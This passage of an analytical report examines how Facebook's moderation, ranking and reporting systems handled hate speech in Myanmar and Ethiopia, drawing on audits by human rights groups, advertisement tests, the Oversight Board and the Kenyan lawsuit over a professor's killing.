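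Facebook had meanwhile commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. Warofka (2018) announced the results for the company in November, in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to create division and incite violence offline, and Facebook agreed. BSR also thought that Facebook alone could not fix the human rights situation in Myanmar.

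Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) goes much further, concluding that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya suffered. It argues mainly that Facebook's ranking systems actively promoted hatred, so removing posts more quickly would never have been enough. Amnesty interviewed ten Rohingya and twelve others, including former Meta staff, and studied internal documents that the whistle-blower Frances Haugen had disclosed. In one, from 2016, Facebook's researchers wrote of extremism that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". According to another, from 2019, the company acted on about 2% of hate speech. These admissions are damaging, but they concern Facebook's systems in general rather than Myanmar in particular. Meta, citing lawsuits, declined to tell Amnesty what it had done in Myanmar before 2017.

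A group of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh asked Meta for $1 million, about 0.002% of its 2021 profits, to fund education in the camps. Meta refused, saying that it does not directly engage in philanthropy. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to remedy it. Amnesty argues that the refugees were asking for such a remedy, and that Meta wrongly treated their request as an appeal for charity. Other claimants filed suits against the company in Britain and the United States in December 2021.

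### What Facebook changed

*U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'* (Jamieson and Whittaker, 2018) reported that Facebook banned several senior military officials in August 2018, on the day the UN mission published its findings. Those it removed that year included the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Facebook also accepted that its rules had to take account of local conditions, and hired people who knew Myanmar. By late 2018 it had 99 native speakers reviewing posts, according to Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*. This was up from four in 2015, but about an eighth of the number Petersen had calculated.

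Devex also quotes Facebook's figures on proactive detection. In the last quarter of 2017, the company found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content, the share was 63%. This share can rise without any improvement in the software, because it also depends on how much users report. If software finds 13 hateful posts and users report 87 others, the rate is 13%. If the users lose patience and report only 8, the rate rises to 62%. Facebook's software probably did improve, but a count of the hateful posts that everyone missed would be better evidence.

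Outside observers saw mixed results. In August 2018 Reuters found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments, images and videos still online, some of them six years old. Rio told Frontier Myanmar, for its article *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, that she had noticed more mistaken decisions in the third quarter of that year, though she considered Facebook's support for the move to Unicode very important. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) has since tested how well the company responds.

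### How much violence did Facebook add?

The military and others used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for prosecutions, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. According to the summary in Progressive Voice's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the pages shared administrators and internet addresses, often posted the same material within minutes of one another, and had clear ties to the military. Dawn (2024) reports that the campaign continued while soldiers were burning villages.

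It is much harder to say how many people would have escaped death, rape or expulsion without Facebook. The persecution was decades old. Hardly anyone in Myanmar was online during the violence of 2012, which followed a campaign of hatred that the UN mission traced to publications, speeches and rallies. In 2017 most of the perpetrators were soldiers under orders, and the army had begun moving troops into northern Rakhine in early August, before the ARSA attacks. BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg's attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018) reports that some people in Myanmar said blaming Facebook would not solve problems with much deeper roots.

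Facebook may still have made the atrocities worse. Rakhine civilians took part in some of the attacks, and the activists argue that years of posts had led the public to fear the Rohingya and accept the army's account. The Mandalay riots and the Messenger panic are clearer examples of particular messages leading to violence, though on a far smaller scale.

The available numbers do not show how much Facebook added to the violence. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions with them rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017. The rise could mean that online hatred was helping to cause the violence, but it would also be expected if people were reacting to news of the ARSA attacks. Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "contributed" does not include an estimate either. In the field of business and human rights, a company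 can meet that standard by making abuses easier, so Meta could meet it whether the death toll would have been 1% or 30% lower without Facebook.

Economists have estimated such an effect for radio. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a station broadcasting hatred of Tutsis with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 genocide to the broadcasts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of Facebook in Myanmar. Comparing Rakhine villages with good and bad mobile coverage would be a start, but it would miss any effect Facebook had on public support for the operation or on the views of the many soldiers who came from other parts of the country.

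### What a working channel could have stopped

A good emergency channel would have helped with some of these cases. Reviewers who read Burmese could have removed the post about the human rights defender in hours, and software that matched copies could have caught the reposts. With a report button in Messenger, Facebook might have learned of the chain messages on the first day instead of the fourth. Reports work well for threats against particular people and sudden rumours, because someone can see the danger and quick action makes a difference.

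Reports would have done much less against the military's own campaign. Most of the 43 pages had no visible connection with the army, and some appeared to be about celebrities, according to The Daily Star's *Facebook Pages*. A reader could report a hateful post on one of them without knowing that the same people ran dozens of others. Only Facebook could see the shared administrators and addresses. It removed all 43 in 2018, 37 for coordinated deception and six for links to people or organisations it had banned, according to Progressive Voice's *Reports on Myanmar military's anti-Rohingya hate speech campaign* (2024). A network that Facebook attributed to members of the police stayed up until April 2020, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020).

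Deleting posts in August 2017, however quickly, could not have stopped the troops, who were in position before the burning of villages began. About 80% of the burning took place in the first three weeks. Facebook could have done more in earlier years by investigating Ma Ba Tha's network or keeping the group's most prominent preacher, the monk Wirathu, off the site. It restricted him from 2015, but he kept coming back with new accounts. Even if Facebook had acted more effectively in those years, the army would still have had its own media and the support of much of the press.

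Facebook staff heard in March 2015 that genocide was possible, and 13 months later the company launched Instant Articles in Myanmar. The activists know of no study of the human rights risks before the launch. An emergency contact could have passed on more warnings, but someone with authority over products and budgets also needed to be willing to act on them.

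## Myanmar, 2025–2026: a test of Facebook's report and appeal buttons

In the 2010s Facebook told activists in Myanmar that people there were not reporting enough. Human Rights Myanmar has since tested what happens when people report posts. Between August 2025 and July 2026 its researchers looked for hate speech on the three platforms most used in the country and found 612 posts: 301 on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. They were not trying to measure which platform had the most hate speech, and so far they have published detailed results only for Facebook. They could not have tested Telegram the same way, because it never told them whether anyone had reviewed a report and it has no comparable appeal process.

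The researchers judged posts by international human rights law, using the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework for deciding when speech is harmful enough to restrict. Its criteria are the social and political context, the speaker's influence and intent, the content and form of the message, how far it has spread, and how likely it is to contribute to harm. The researchers included a post in the sample only if they thought the law would allow or require restricting it.

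About 75% of the Facebook posts used slurs or mocked people's identity, 61% accused a whole group of being criminals, terrorists or a security threat, and 22% relied on invented events, fake quotes or misleading images. Many posts did more than one of these things. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Only about 1% incited imminent physical harm, partly because the researchers reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out of the sample. The results therefore do not cover the most urgent kind of report.

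### What the buttons added

The researchers watched each of the 232 Facebook posts for a month without intervening, and 132 disappeared. They then reported the remaining 100 as hateful speech, using several ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organisation. Facebook accepted 3 of these reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. The researchers appealed all 89 rejections. Facebook accepted 13 appeals (15%), rejected 68 and left 8 undecided.

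| Stage | Posts at this stage | Posts removed | Posts still online | Share of all 232 still online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of watching | 232 | 132 | 100 | 43% |
| Reports | 100 | 3 | 97 | 42% |
| Appeals | 89 | 13 | 84 | 36% |

Facebook removed 16 posts, or 7% of the sample, in response to the reports and appeals. There were 189 submissions in all, about 12 for every post removed. A user who gave up after the first rejection would have succeeded 3% of the time.

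Appeals worked better than reports. Facebook agreed to act on only 3 of the 100 posts when they were first reported and on 13 more after appeals, which suggests that the first reviews were poor. This comparison relies on Facebook's own decisions, so it holds even if the researchers' definition of hate speech is too broad.

The process was also slow, with a median wait of 4 days for a report and another 6.5 days for an appeal. Most people who see a post see it soon after it goes up, so a procedure that takes ten days is of little use to someone the post endangers. In October 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two viral Facebook clips appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight. According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), police believe the clips triggered the attack, and one of the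 Rohingya men shown says that someone misused his photograph to make them.

### Rejections after exactly 96 hours

Most report rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers sent the report, and most appeal rejections arrived exactly 156 hours after they sent the appeal. More than 100 submissions followed this pattern. Facebook's acceptances arrived at irregular times.

The researchers suggest that Facebook may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline before a person or program has properly assessed them, to stop the backlog from growing. They cannot prove this and list more innocent explanations. Facebook may process reports in batches, or the times may reflect how its queues work or its internal targets for answering.

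Batch processing looks like the weakest of these explanations. If a program cleared the queue every midnight, a report sent at 9 a.m. would wait six hours longer than one sent at 3 p.m. Identical waits suggest a timer that starts separately for each report. The timer might control only when Facebook announces a decision it has already made, but then acceptances should have followed the timetable too. If more than 100 of the 157 rejections came at the fixed intervals, about ten of the 16 acceptances should have too. The remaining possibility is that Facebook acts on acceptances immediately and holds back only rejections.

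Meta has automatically closed user reports and appeals before. In February 2023 a user reported a photograph of a Syrian activist three times. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its content decisions, that it had closed the reports automatically, as it does when nobody reviews the content within 48 hours. It removed the post for bullying and harassment only after the Board took up the case. The Board also found that in May 2023 Meta had automatically closed a user's appeal about Holocaust denial on Instagram, under a policy from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it was short of reviewers. Meta has since changed how this automation works, according to its *Holocaust Denial Post*, updated in March 2024. Users whose appeals are handled automatically receive a message that this is a standard decision made by Meta's technology.

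Given this history, automatic closure is the most likely explanation for the pattern in Myanmar, although the deadlines differ from the one Meta described in 2023. If so, most of the rejections don't show whether the posts broke the rules. Facebook could at least tell people when it has closed a report without reviewing it.

### How much the study can support

The researchers found the posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other groups, so the sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar. Posts that Facebook's software deleted within minutes were unlikely to be included, so the 57% that disappeared in the first month could understate how much hate speech Facebook removes. The figure could also overstate this, because keyword searches tend to find posts with recognisable slurs, which are probably also the easiest for software to find.

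It is also unclear who deleted those 132 posts, because Facebook displays the same notice whether its software removed a post, a reviewer removed it after a report, or the author deleted it. Other users may have reported some of the 132, so user reports and appeals could be responsible for as few as 16 of the 148 removals or, in theory, for all of them. The figure of 16 covers only the removals that the researchers' own reports and appeals added after a month.

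By then they were reporting difficult cases, since a post that has been up for a month has got past Facebook's software and perhaps past several earlier reports. Someone who reports an obvious slur on the day it appears may well have a success rate above 3%.

Some of the rejections may have been correct under Facebook's rules. The researchers argue that a post bad enough to restrict under international law would generally break those rules too, because the rules are broader than the law and Meta says the Rabat Plan informs them. This presumption is reasonable, but Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Meta had loosened its rules seven months before the study began. Outsiders cannot check the posts because the researchers withheld them to avoid spreading the hatred.

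Among the six filters, a rejection could therefore be a failure of capture, if nobody properly examined the report, or of scope, if Facebook examined it and did not count the post as hate speech. More reviewers would help with capture but not scope.

These objections narrow what can be concluded from the headline figures, but the remaining findings are still damaging. A person in Myanmar who reported a month-old post of this kind could rarely get it removed, usually waited days for an answer, and had little chance of success without appealing. Facebook's first reviews missed most of the posts it later agreed to act on. The study cannot show what share of hate speech Facebook catches in Myanmar, or whether that share has risen since 2017.

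### Eight advertisements

In an earlier test with much more blatant material, the campaign group Global Witness took eight real examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN mission's findings and submitted them to Facebook as advertisements in Burmese. Some called for killing Rohingya, and others compared them to animals or demanded their exclusion. Facebook, which says it reviews advertisements before they run, mainly with automated tools, approved all eight. Global Witness had scheduled them for a future date and deleted each one after Facebook's decision, so nobody saw them. Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022) reprints the account by Global Witness, which reported that Facebook did not respond to the findings.

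Eight advertisements are a small sample, but enough to rule out a good detector. If Facebook had caught half of such advertisements, all eight would have got through only once in 256 attempts; if it had caught 30%, the chance would have been about 6%. These figures assume that the eight were independent, but they could have shared a weakness, since all were images and the software had to read the Burmese text in them before it could judge its meaning.

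The results from 2022, when Facebook caught none of eight advertisements, and 2025–26, when the figure was 132 of 232 posts, do not establish that Facebook improved, because the tests differed. The advertisements went through a single review before publication, while the posts were online for a month, during which software, other users and the people who posted them could have acted. The advertisement test is more useful because it fills a gap in the later study: none of its examples could be called borderline. It also took place after years of extra investment in Myanmar. Activists there told Amnesty International in 2022 that Meta had improved some aspects of its moderation.

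### Meta's retreat from proactive detection

Meta cut back its automated enforcement before the Human Rights Myanmar study began. In a video on 7 January, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said Meta would focus its automated systems on illegal content and "high-severity violations", and do less proactive enforcement against everything else.

Meta said its old approach removed too many posts that had broken no rules. Some of its usual critics agreed that this was a problem. The EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that Meta had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content. Wrongful removals can hurt the people hate speech rules are meant to protect. For example, a Rohingya user who quotes a slur to expose it could lose the post.

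Human Rights Myanmar compiled Meta's worldwide figures for Facebook from before and after the change. The last row of the table is the number of deletions multiplied by the share that users had reported first.

| | Violence and incitement, second half of 2024 | Violence and incitement, second half of 2025 | Hateful conduct, second half of 2024 | Hateful conduct, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
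| Deletions | 11.5 million | 1.4 million | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share found before a user report | 98% | 71–81% | 95% | 66–74% |
| Deletions after a user report | 0.2 million | 0.3–0.4 million | 0.6 million | 0.7–0.9 million |

Deletions that did not depend on a user report fell by about 20 million across the two categories, while deletions after a user report rose by at most 0.4 million. User reports therefore accounted for a larger share of the remaining deletions, but the increase was far too small to replace the automated detection that Meta had given up.

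Some of those 20 million posts were harmless, and some would have been allowed under the new rules. But total deletions in the two categories fell by more than four fifths, so a drop in mistaken deletions could explain the whole fall only if most of the earlier deletions had been mistakes.

By August 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). It then began publishing its worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. This was above 90% on Facebook in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and around 91% in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026. Like Meta's figure for wrongful removals, precision does not count harmful posts that stay up.

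Prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules, is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports the company. Meta has repeatedly reported that prevalence stayed steady in most categories. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes increases in the first figures after the announcement, and violent and graphic content rose again in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributed to real-world events. Even so, if the company had stopped removing millions of widely seen hateful posts, the estimate for hateful conduct should have risen, unless the looser rules no longer prohibited many of them.

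A large rise in hateful conduct in Myanmar would barely change the worldwide average. If the country accounted for 0.5% of Facebook views, and hateful conduct made up 0.02% of views everywhere, doubling hateful conduct in Myanmar would raise the worldwide figure only to 0.0201%. Meta does not publish these figures by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cutback left more hatred online there. Human Rights Myanmar notes that its results coincided with the cutback but does not claim that the cutback caused them.

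Meta is changing its systems again. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, describes more advanced models that cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the company's previous systems covered about 80 languages. Meta says these models are better at interpreting context and coded slang, which most of the posts in the Myanmar sample would require. Users will still be able to report posts and appeal. But APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) points out that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included staff who worked on platform safety. Meta could repeat the study itself to find out how well the new arrangement works in Burmese, and it would know why each post disappeared.

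## Ethiopia, 2020–2026: unanswered reports and a lawsuit in Kenya

In October 2021 an Ethiopian named Abrham Meareg reported Facebook posts that accused his father, a chemistry professor, of helping to massacre people. Facebook took four weeks to answer, and by then gunmen had killed his father. Abrham sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. The court has ruled that it can hear the case but has not yet heard the merits.

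### The war in Tigray

The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a party from Ethiopia's northern Tigray region, dominated the national government from 1991 until protests brought Abiy Ahmed to power in 2018. It refused to join Abiy's new party, and in September 2020 it held a regional election that the federal government declared void. On 4 November 2020 Abiy announced that Tigrayan forces had attacked army bases, and sent troops into Tigray. The war spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions and lasted until a truce in November 2022. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), the fullest account of Facebook's part in the war, cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths. Amnesty found that all sides had committed war crimes, and that Amhara officials and security forces had committed crimes against humanity against Tigrayans in Western Tigray.

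The day after the war began, the government cut off internet and telephone services in Tigray, and the shutdown lasted nearly two years. People there could hardly have reported a Facebook post even if they had known about it. Tigrayans elsewhere in Ethiopia lived among neighbours who could still read what Facebook showed them. In July 2021 Abiy posted that Tigrayan forces were "weeds" and a "cancer". Other users called Tigrayans in general "junta" or "daytime hyena". Lucy Kassa, an Ethiopian journalist, told Amnesty that people reported their Tigrayan neighbours to the police because of such posts.

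### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, taught at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 "BDU Staff", an anonymous Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers, posted his photograph and claimed that he was hiding at the university after carrying out "abuses". The next day it named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping with massacres and TPLF attacks and stealing huge sums of money. Commenters called him a snake, and some asked why people were wasting time on Facebook instead of going to his house. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the accusation that he supported and funded militants as false.

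A friend told Abrham about the posts, and from 14 October he reported them several times under different categories. On 3 November a group of men followed his father home from the university and shot him in the legs and chest. According to the lawsuit, he lay in the street for seven hours while the men threatened to shoot anyone who helped him. Facebook first answered Abrham on 11 November. By his account, one of the posts stayed online until December 2022, the month he sued.

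Some later accounts give a different date for the killing. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) puts it in October 2021, but the lawsuit gives 3 November. The November date also fits Abrham's statement to Amnesty that Facebook answered eight days too late.

The posts and the killing are much better documented than the connection between them. Abrham was not there, but neighbours who saw the attack told him that the killers kept mentioning the Facebook post. His mother, Nigist Hailu, says the police told her that the attackers had called her husband "junta", a word that commenters had also used. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are separate and both suggest a connection. Abrham also alleges that Facebook's algorithms promoted the posts, and he believes his father would be alive if the company had removed them. No court has tested either claim. The killers could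 have found out where a well-known professor lived without Facebook, but removing the posts would at least have stopped new readers from finding the accusations and the name of his neighbourhood there.

Abrham passed every filter up to disclosure because he knew about the posts, could see them and reported them to Meta, which could remove them. His reports apparently failed at capture, since nobody answered them in time. Local organisations in Meta's Trusted Partner programme also flagged the posts that October, but Meta agreed only to monitor them. That was a failure of scope, because staff knew about the posts but did not think they should be removed. Faster reviews alone might not have saved Abrham's father if the reviewers had taken the same view.

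A second killing shows that reporting systems don't help people who are unaware of a threat or don't take it seriously. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting an armed group. One post listed him with eight other people and asked readers to make sure the information reached the intelligence service. The posts had been online for almost two years when gunmen killed him and his son Dawit in late 2022. Relatives told his daughter that the attackers had repeated the accusations from Facebook. Itsay had seen the posts but underestimated them, and most of his family learned about them only after his death.

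### What Meta knew

Meta received warnings about Ethiopia before the war. David Kaye, then the UN expert on freedom of expression, visited in December 2019 and urged social media companies to set up "regular and rapid-reaction mechanisms" for civil society to report the most worrying content. At a meeting the same year, about 20 Ethiopian activists told Meta's East Africa team that Facebook was showing them harmful posts they did not want. An official answered that the algorithm only showed people what they were interested in. Hadush, a Tigrayan activist who met the team that year, recalls crying as he told them Ethiopia was heading for war.

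In June 2020 Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer, was murdered. Calls for revenge spread on Facebook, and mobs attacked people. Soon afterwards, Meta translated its rules into Amharic for the first time. On 27 July civil society groups sent the company an open letter asking it to stop promoting posts that incited violence, temporarily change how sharing worked, and study its effect on human rights in Ethiopia. Meta replied in October, a few weeks before the war, that it had already built and deployed "multiple interventions" against inflammatory content.

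Meta's own staff were less confident. The documents that Frances Haugen disclosed, which Amnesty cites partly from press reports, include these assessments:

| Date | What Meta's documents recorded |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | "Significant gaps" in the data used to find harmful posts in the countries most at risk, including Ethiopia |
| 2020 | No automated detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, and too little capacity to moderate Amharic |
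| 2020 | Existing measures not enough to stop harmful content from spreading in Ethiopia |
| 2021 | A "dire" risk of violence in Ethiopia, and a score of zero out of three for Meta's capacity to deal with violent and inciting posts there |
| 2021 | The lowest completion rate for user reports of any at-risk country |

The completion rate is the share of people who finish a report after starting one. As in Myanmar, Meta partly blamed users for a problem with its own tool. It cited low digital literacy, but its reporting screens were confusing and not properly available in local languages.

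Meta's language coverage improved slowly during the war. From 2019, the contractor Sama moderated African content for Meta from Nairobi, Kenya. Sama had about 25 people covering Ethiopia in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. That was one for every 4.7 million inhabitants, although only a minority of inhabitants used Facebook. In the first half of 2021, when the war had already lasted several months, Meta put Amharic and Oromo on a list of languages that needed better automated detection.

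Hiring people who knew the languages was not enough if nobody acted on what they noticed. Taye, a former Sama moderator, told Amnesty that when his team spotted a new term of abuse, they reported it to quality analysts, who passed it on to specialists in Ireland, and that an answer could take months. Some moderators also said they had to judge each item in 50 to 55 seconds, which Sama disputes. That would leave little time to notice that the comments beneath an accusation against a named professor made it dangerous.

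### How the ranking system rewarded comments

Amnesty argues that Meta's main failure was in ranking, and that better moderation could not have made up for it. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that scores posts by how people respond to them. An internal document, probably from 2020, lists 15 points for a comment, 2 for a "love" reaction, 1.5 for a reshare and none for an "angry" reaction. The rules excluded some comments, such as those of a single character, but no exclusion covered hatred or calls for violence.

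Facebook had therefore stopped rewarding angry-face reactions but still rewarded angry comments as much as friendly ones. In May 2021 a pro-government account posted a photograph of Lucy Kassa and called for her arrest. She had already fled to Nairobi because of earlier threats, and now had to leave again. The post received more than 1,000 comments, some of which called for people to stone or rape her. Under the weights in the document, 1,000 comments would have been worth up to 15,000 points, as much as 7,500 "love" reactions. Facebook changed the weights several times, so the actual score may have differed.

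Employees had found a partial remedy. In a 2019 experiment, limiting how far posts could spread through reshares reduced several kinds of harm, including calls to violence, but also lowered the interaction score. According to an internal note from April 2020 on milder measures than removal, "Mark doesn't think we should go broad", and Meta would not launch them if they materially damaged the score. Amnesty reads this as Mark Zuckerberg putting engagement before safety. However, the same note lists Ethiopia as an at-risk country where temporary experiments would go ahead, so it does not prove that he blocked these measures there.

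None of this shows how much the ranking system added to the violence. Amnesty interviewed six affected people and nine experts and studied the leaked documents, but did not measure how many people saw particular posts because of the algorithm. As in its Myanmar report, it concludes that Meta "contributed" to abuses but does not estimate by how much. Amnesty also has a stake in the outcome of the Kenyan case, because it is an interested party and one of the claimants worked for it. In October 2023, a UN commission on Ethiopia reached a similar but more cautious view, finding that hate speech, especially online, had worsened tensions between communities and exposed people to incitement and calls for violence. The commission did not determine how far this had contributed to the violence itself, and it called for an independent investigation.

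### The Oversight Board's recommendation

The Oversight Board had already asked Meta for such an investigation. Its case began with an Amharic post from July 2021, which alleged that the TPLF had killed and raped people in Raya Kobo and other towns, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped. Meta's Amharic classifier flagged the post, a reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second Amharic-speaking reviewer confirmed the decision on appeal. In August Meta overruled both reviewers and restored the post. The Board decided that it did break the rules, though under the ban on inciting violence rather than the one on hate speech.

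In December 2021 the Board recommended an independent study of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hatred and unverified rumours in Ethiopia. (Amnesty's summary mistakenly dates the decision to February 2021, before the post existed.) The study was to take six months, cover the period from June 2020, and check whether Meta's language skills were good enough to protect users. In January 2022 Meta answered that it would "assess the feasibility" of the study, and noted that such studies can take a lot of time. Recommendations of this kind do not bind Meta, and by October 2023 Amnesty had found no sign that the work had begun.

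### Meta's account, and a test with advertisements

Meta says it completed a human rights assessment before Ethiopia's 2021 election, though it published only a summary of the steps it took. On 9 November 2021, six days after the professor's death, it announced better enforcement against hate speech and limits on posts that had passed through more than two reshares. In a letter to Amnesty in September 2023, it wrote that it had simplified its reporting tools, hired more Ethiopians, invested in proactive detection and sent staff to meet officials and activists in Addis Ababa. By then it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. These are Ethiopia's four most widely spoken languages, so the gap is smaller than Amnesty's comparison with the 85 languages spoken there suggests. Meta did not say whether it had used its emergency ranking measures in Ethiopia, as it had around the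 2020 US election. In October 2023 it told Amnesty that it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the findings but could not say more because of the lawsuit.

In June 2022, after most of these improvements, Global Witness tested how well Facebook could detect hate speech in Amharic. With Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, it submitted 12 text ads that called for killing Amhara, Oromo or Tigrayan people or described them as less than human. Facebook approved all 12. Meta replied that it should not have approved them and pointed to its investments in Ethiopia. About a week later the groups submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too. As in the Myanmar test, the groups withdrew the ads before anyone could see them.

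On the same assumptions as in the Myanmar test, software that caught 30% of such advertisements would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all 14. The advertisements were also plain text rather than images. The Amharic classifier had flagged the much less explicit Raya Kobo post a year earlier, which suggests that Facebook either did not use it on advertisements or used it badly. The next two advertisements should have been the easiest to catch, since Meta had by then learned of the fault. The test does not show how many ordinary posts Facebook missed.

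### A lawsuit in Kenya

On 14 December 2022 Abrham brought his case in the High Court of Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who had researched abuses for Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Tekle lived in Kenya and had received threats on Facebook. When he reported them, Facebook either did not answer or replied much later that the posts broke no rules.

They argue that Meta violated several rights in Kenya's constitution, including the right to life, by recommending and failing to remove incitement, and that it discriminates against African users by protecting them less well than others. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) lists what they want from the company:

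- a formal apology for the professor's murder;
- a fund for victims of violence incited on Facebook, provisionally about $2 billion for ordinary posts and $400 million for sponsored ones (some accounts of the case give $1.6 billion);
- changes to the algorithm, so that it stops promoting hatred and pushes death threats down people's feeds;
- enough moderators for East and Southern Africa.

The last two demands could protect people before anyone attacks them. The fund could compensate only those whom Facebook had already failed.

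Meta mainly disputed the Kenyan court's jurisdiction. It argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply to harm in Ethiopia, that it has no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, and that Sama stopped moderating for it in March 2023. It also argued that the case was a contract dispute, which Facebook's terms of service require to be heard in US courts. Under that argument, affected people who do not use Facebook and never accepted its terms could still have to go to a US court because the platform's users accepted them. The petitioners replied that their claims went well beyond the contract.

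On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the petition. Capital FM reports that he found Kenyan courts had jurisdiction over violations committed by moderators based in Kenya. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) says the decisive fact was that Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. The judge did not find that moderators there had mishandled the posts about the professor. Global Freedom of Expression's summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), says the two sides disagreed about how far Meta's conduct was connected with Kenya, and that he left this for the trial.

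This limits how much the ruling can help other victims. If Meta had moderated Ethiopian posts from Manila, the harm would have been the same, but the petitioners would have lacked their strongest connection with Kenya. A company can also move its contractors. This case could continue after Sama's departure only because the centre was still running when the petitioners filed.

The judge also asked the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges, because the case raised new questions about whether a platform is liable when its AI amplifies harmful content. The main steps so far, partly from the court record in Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), are these:

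| Date | Step | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | The petitioners file the case | – |
| April 2023 | The court lets them serve the papers on Meta in the United States | 4 months |
| 18 September 2023 | Meta asks the court to strike out the petition | 9 months |
| 15 November 2023 | Meta withdraws its earlier support for a larger bench of judges | 11 months |
| 3 April 2025 | The court rejects Meta's objection and refers the case to the Chief Justice | 2 years 4 months |
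| 12 November 2026 | Date set for Meta's arguments against new evidence | 3 years 11 months |

After the 2025 ruling, Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. The hearing in November 2026 concerned whether the petitioners could add evidence to the case, not whether Meta was liable. No decision on the request to add evidence appears to have been published by early December. Other Kenyan cases against the company are also slow. In February, a court postponed its rulings in two suits by former Facebook moderators, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

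Abrham's father died 20 days after his son's first report. A court could not have helped in that time, since getting permission to send Meta the court papers alone took four months. An urgent court order might be quicker where a company has a local office and accepts the court's authority, but Meta contested both points. Someone in Abrham's position needs a person at the company who can read the post, understand the danger and remove the post the same day.

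A lawsuit may still push a company to act sooner for other people. One of the posts about the professor reportedly came down in the month the lawsuit was filed, after more than a year online, though the timing does not prove that the suit was the reason. A judgment against Meta could make it cheaper to run a good emergency procedure than to go without one, but that incentive is weak while the case is undecided. Gathimba writes that the 2022 truce in Tigray has collapsed, so Ethiopians may need the procedure soon.

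## Meta's Trusted Partner programme: escalation through local organisations

Meta's Trusted Partner programme is the closest thing it has to such a procedure. It gives selected civil society organisations a separate channel for reporting death threats, incitement, false accusations, hacked accounts and posts that Meta has wrongly removed. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is itself a partner. The review includes Meta's written answers to questions. In February 2023 Meta had 465 partners in 122 countries.

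### From a partner's email to Meta's policy team

Meta looks for organisations that have monitored social media, want to learn Meta's rules, and represent groups that suffer most from harmful posts. It requires them to be non-profit and free of direct government control, but allows exceptions. It has worked with the UN refugee agency, which governments oversee, and it may accept companies in countries that won't register independent charities. Before admitting an organisation, Meta checks its registration, its press coverage in local languages, any lawsuits against it, and sanctions lists. Since 2022 it has also reviewed each new partnership after three to six months.

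By Meta's account, a report then goes through these steps:

1. Someone at the partner organisation emails Meta from an approved address, or uses a reporting tool in the app, which requires a personal account. Meta told Internews that it could have at most six approved addresses.
2. Meta sends an automatic acknowledgement. In 2023, a report from any other address simply disappeared, and the sender got no warning.
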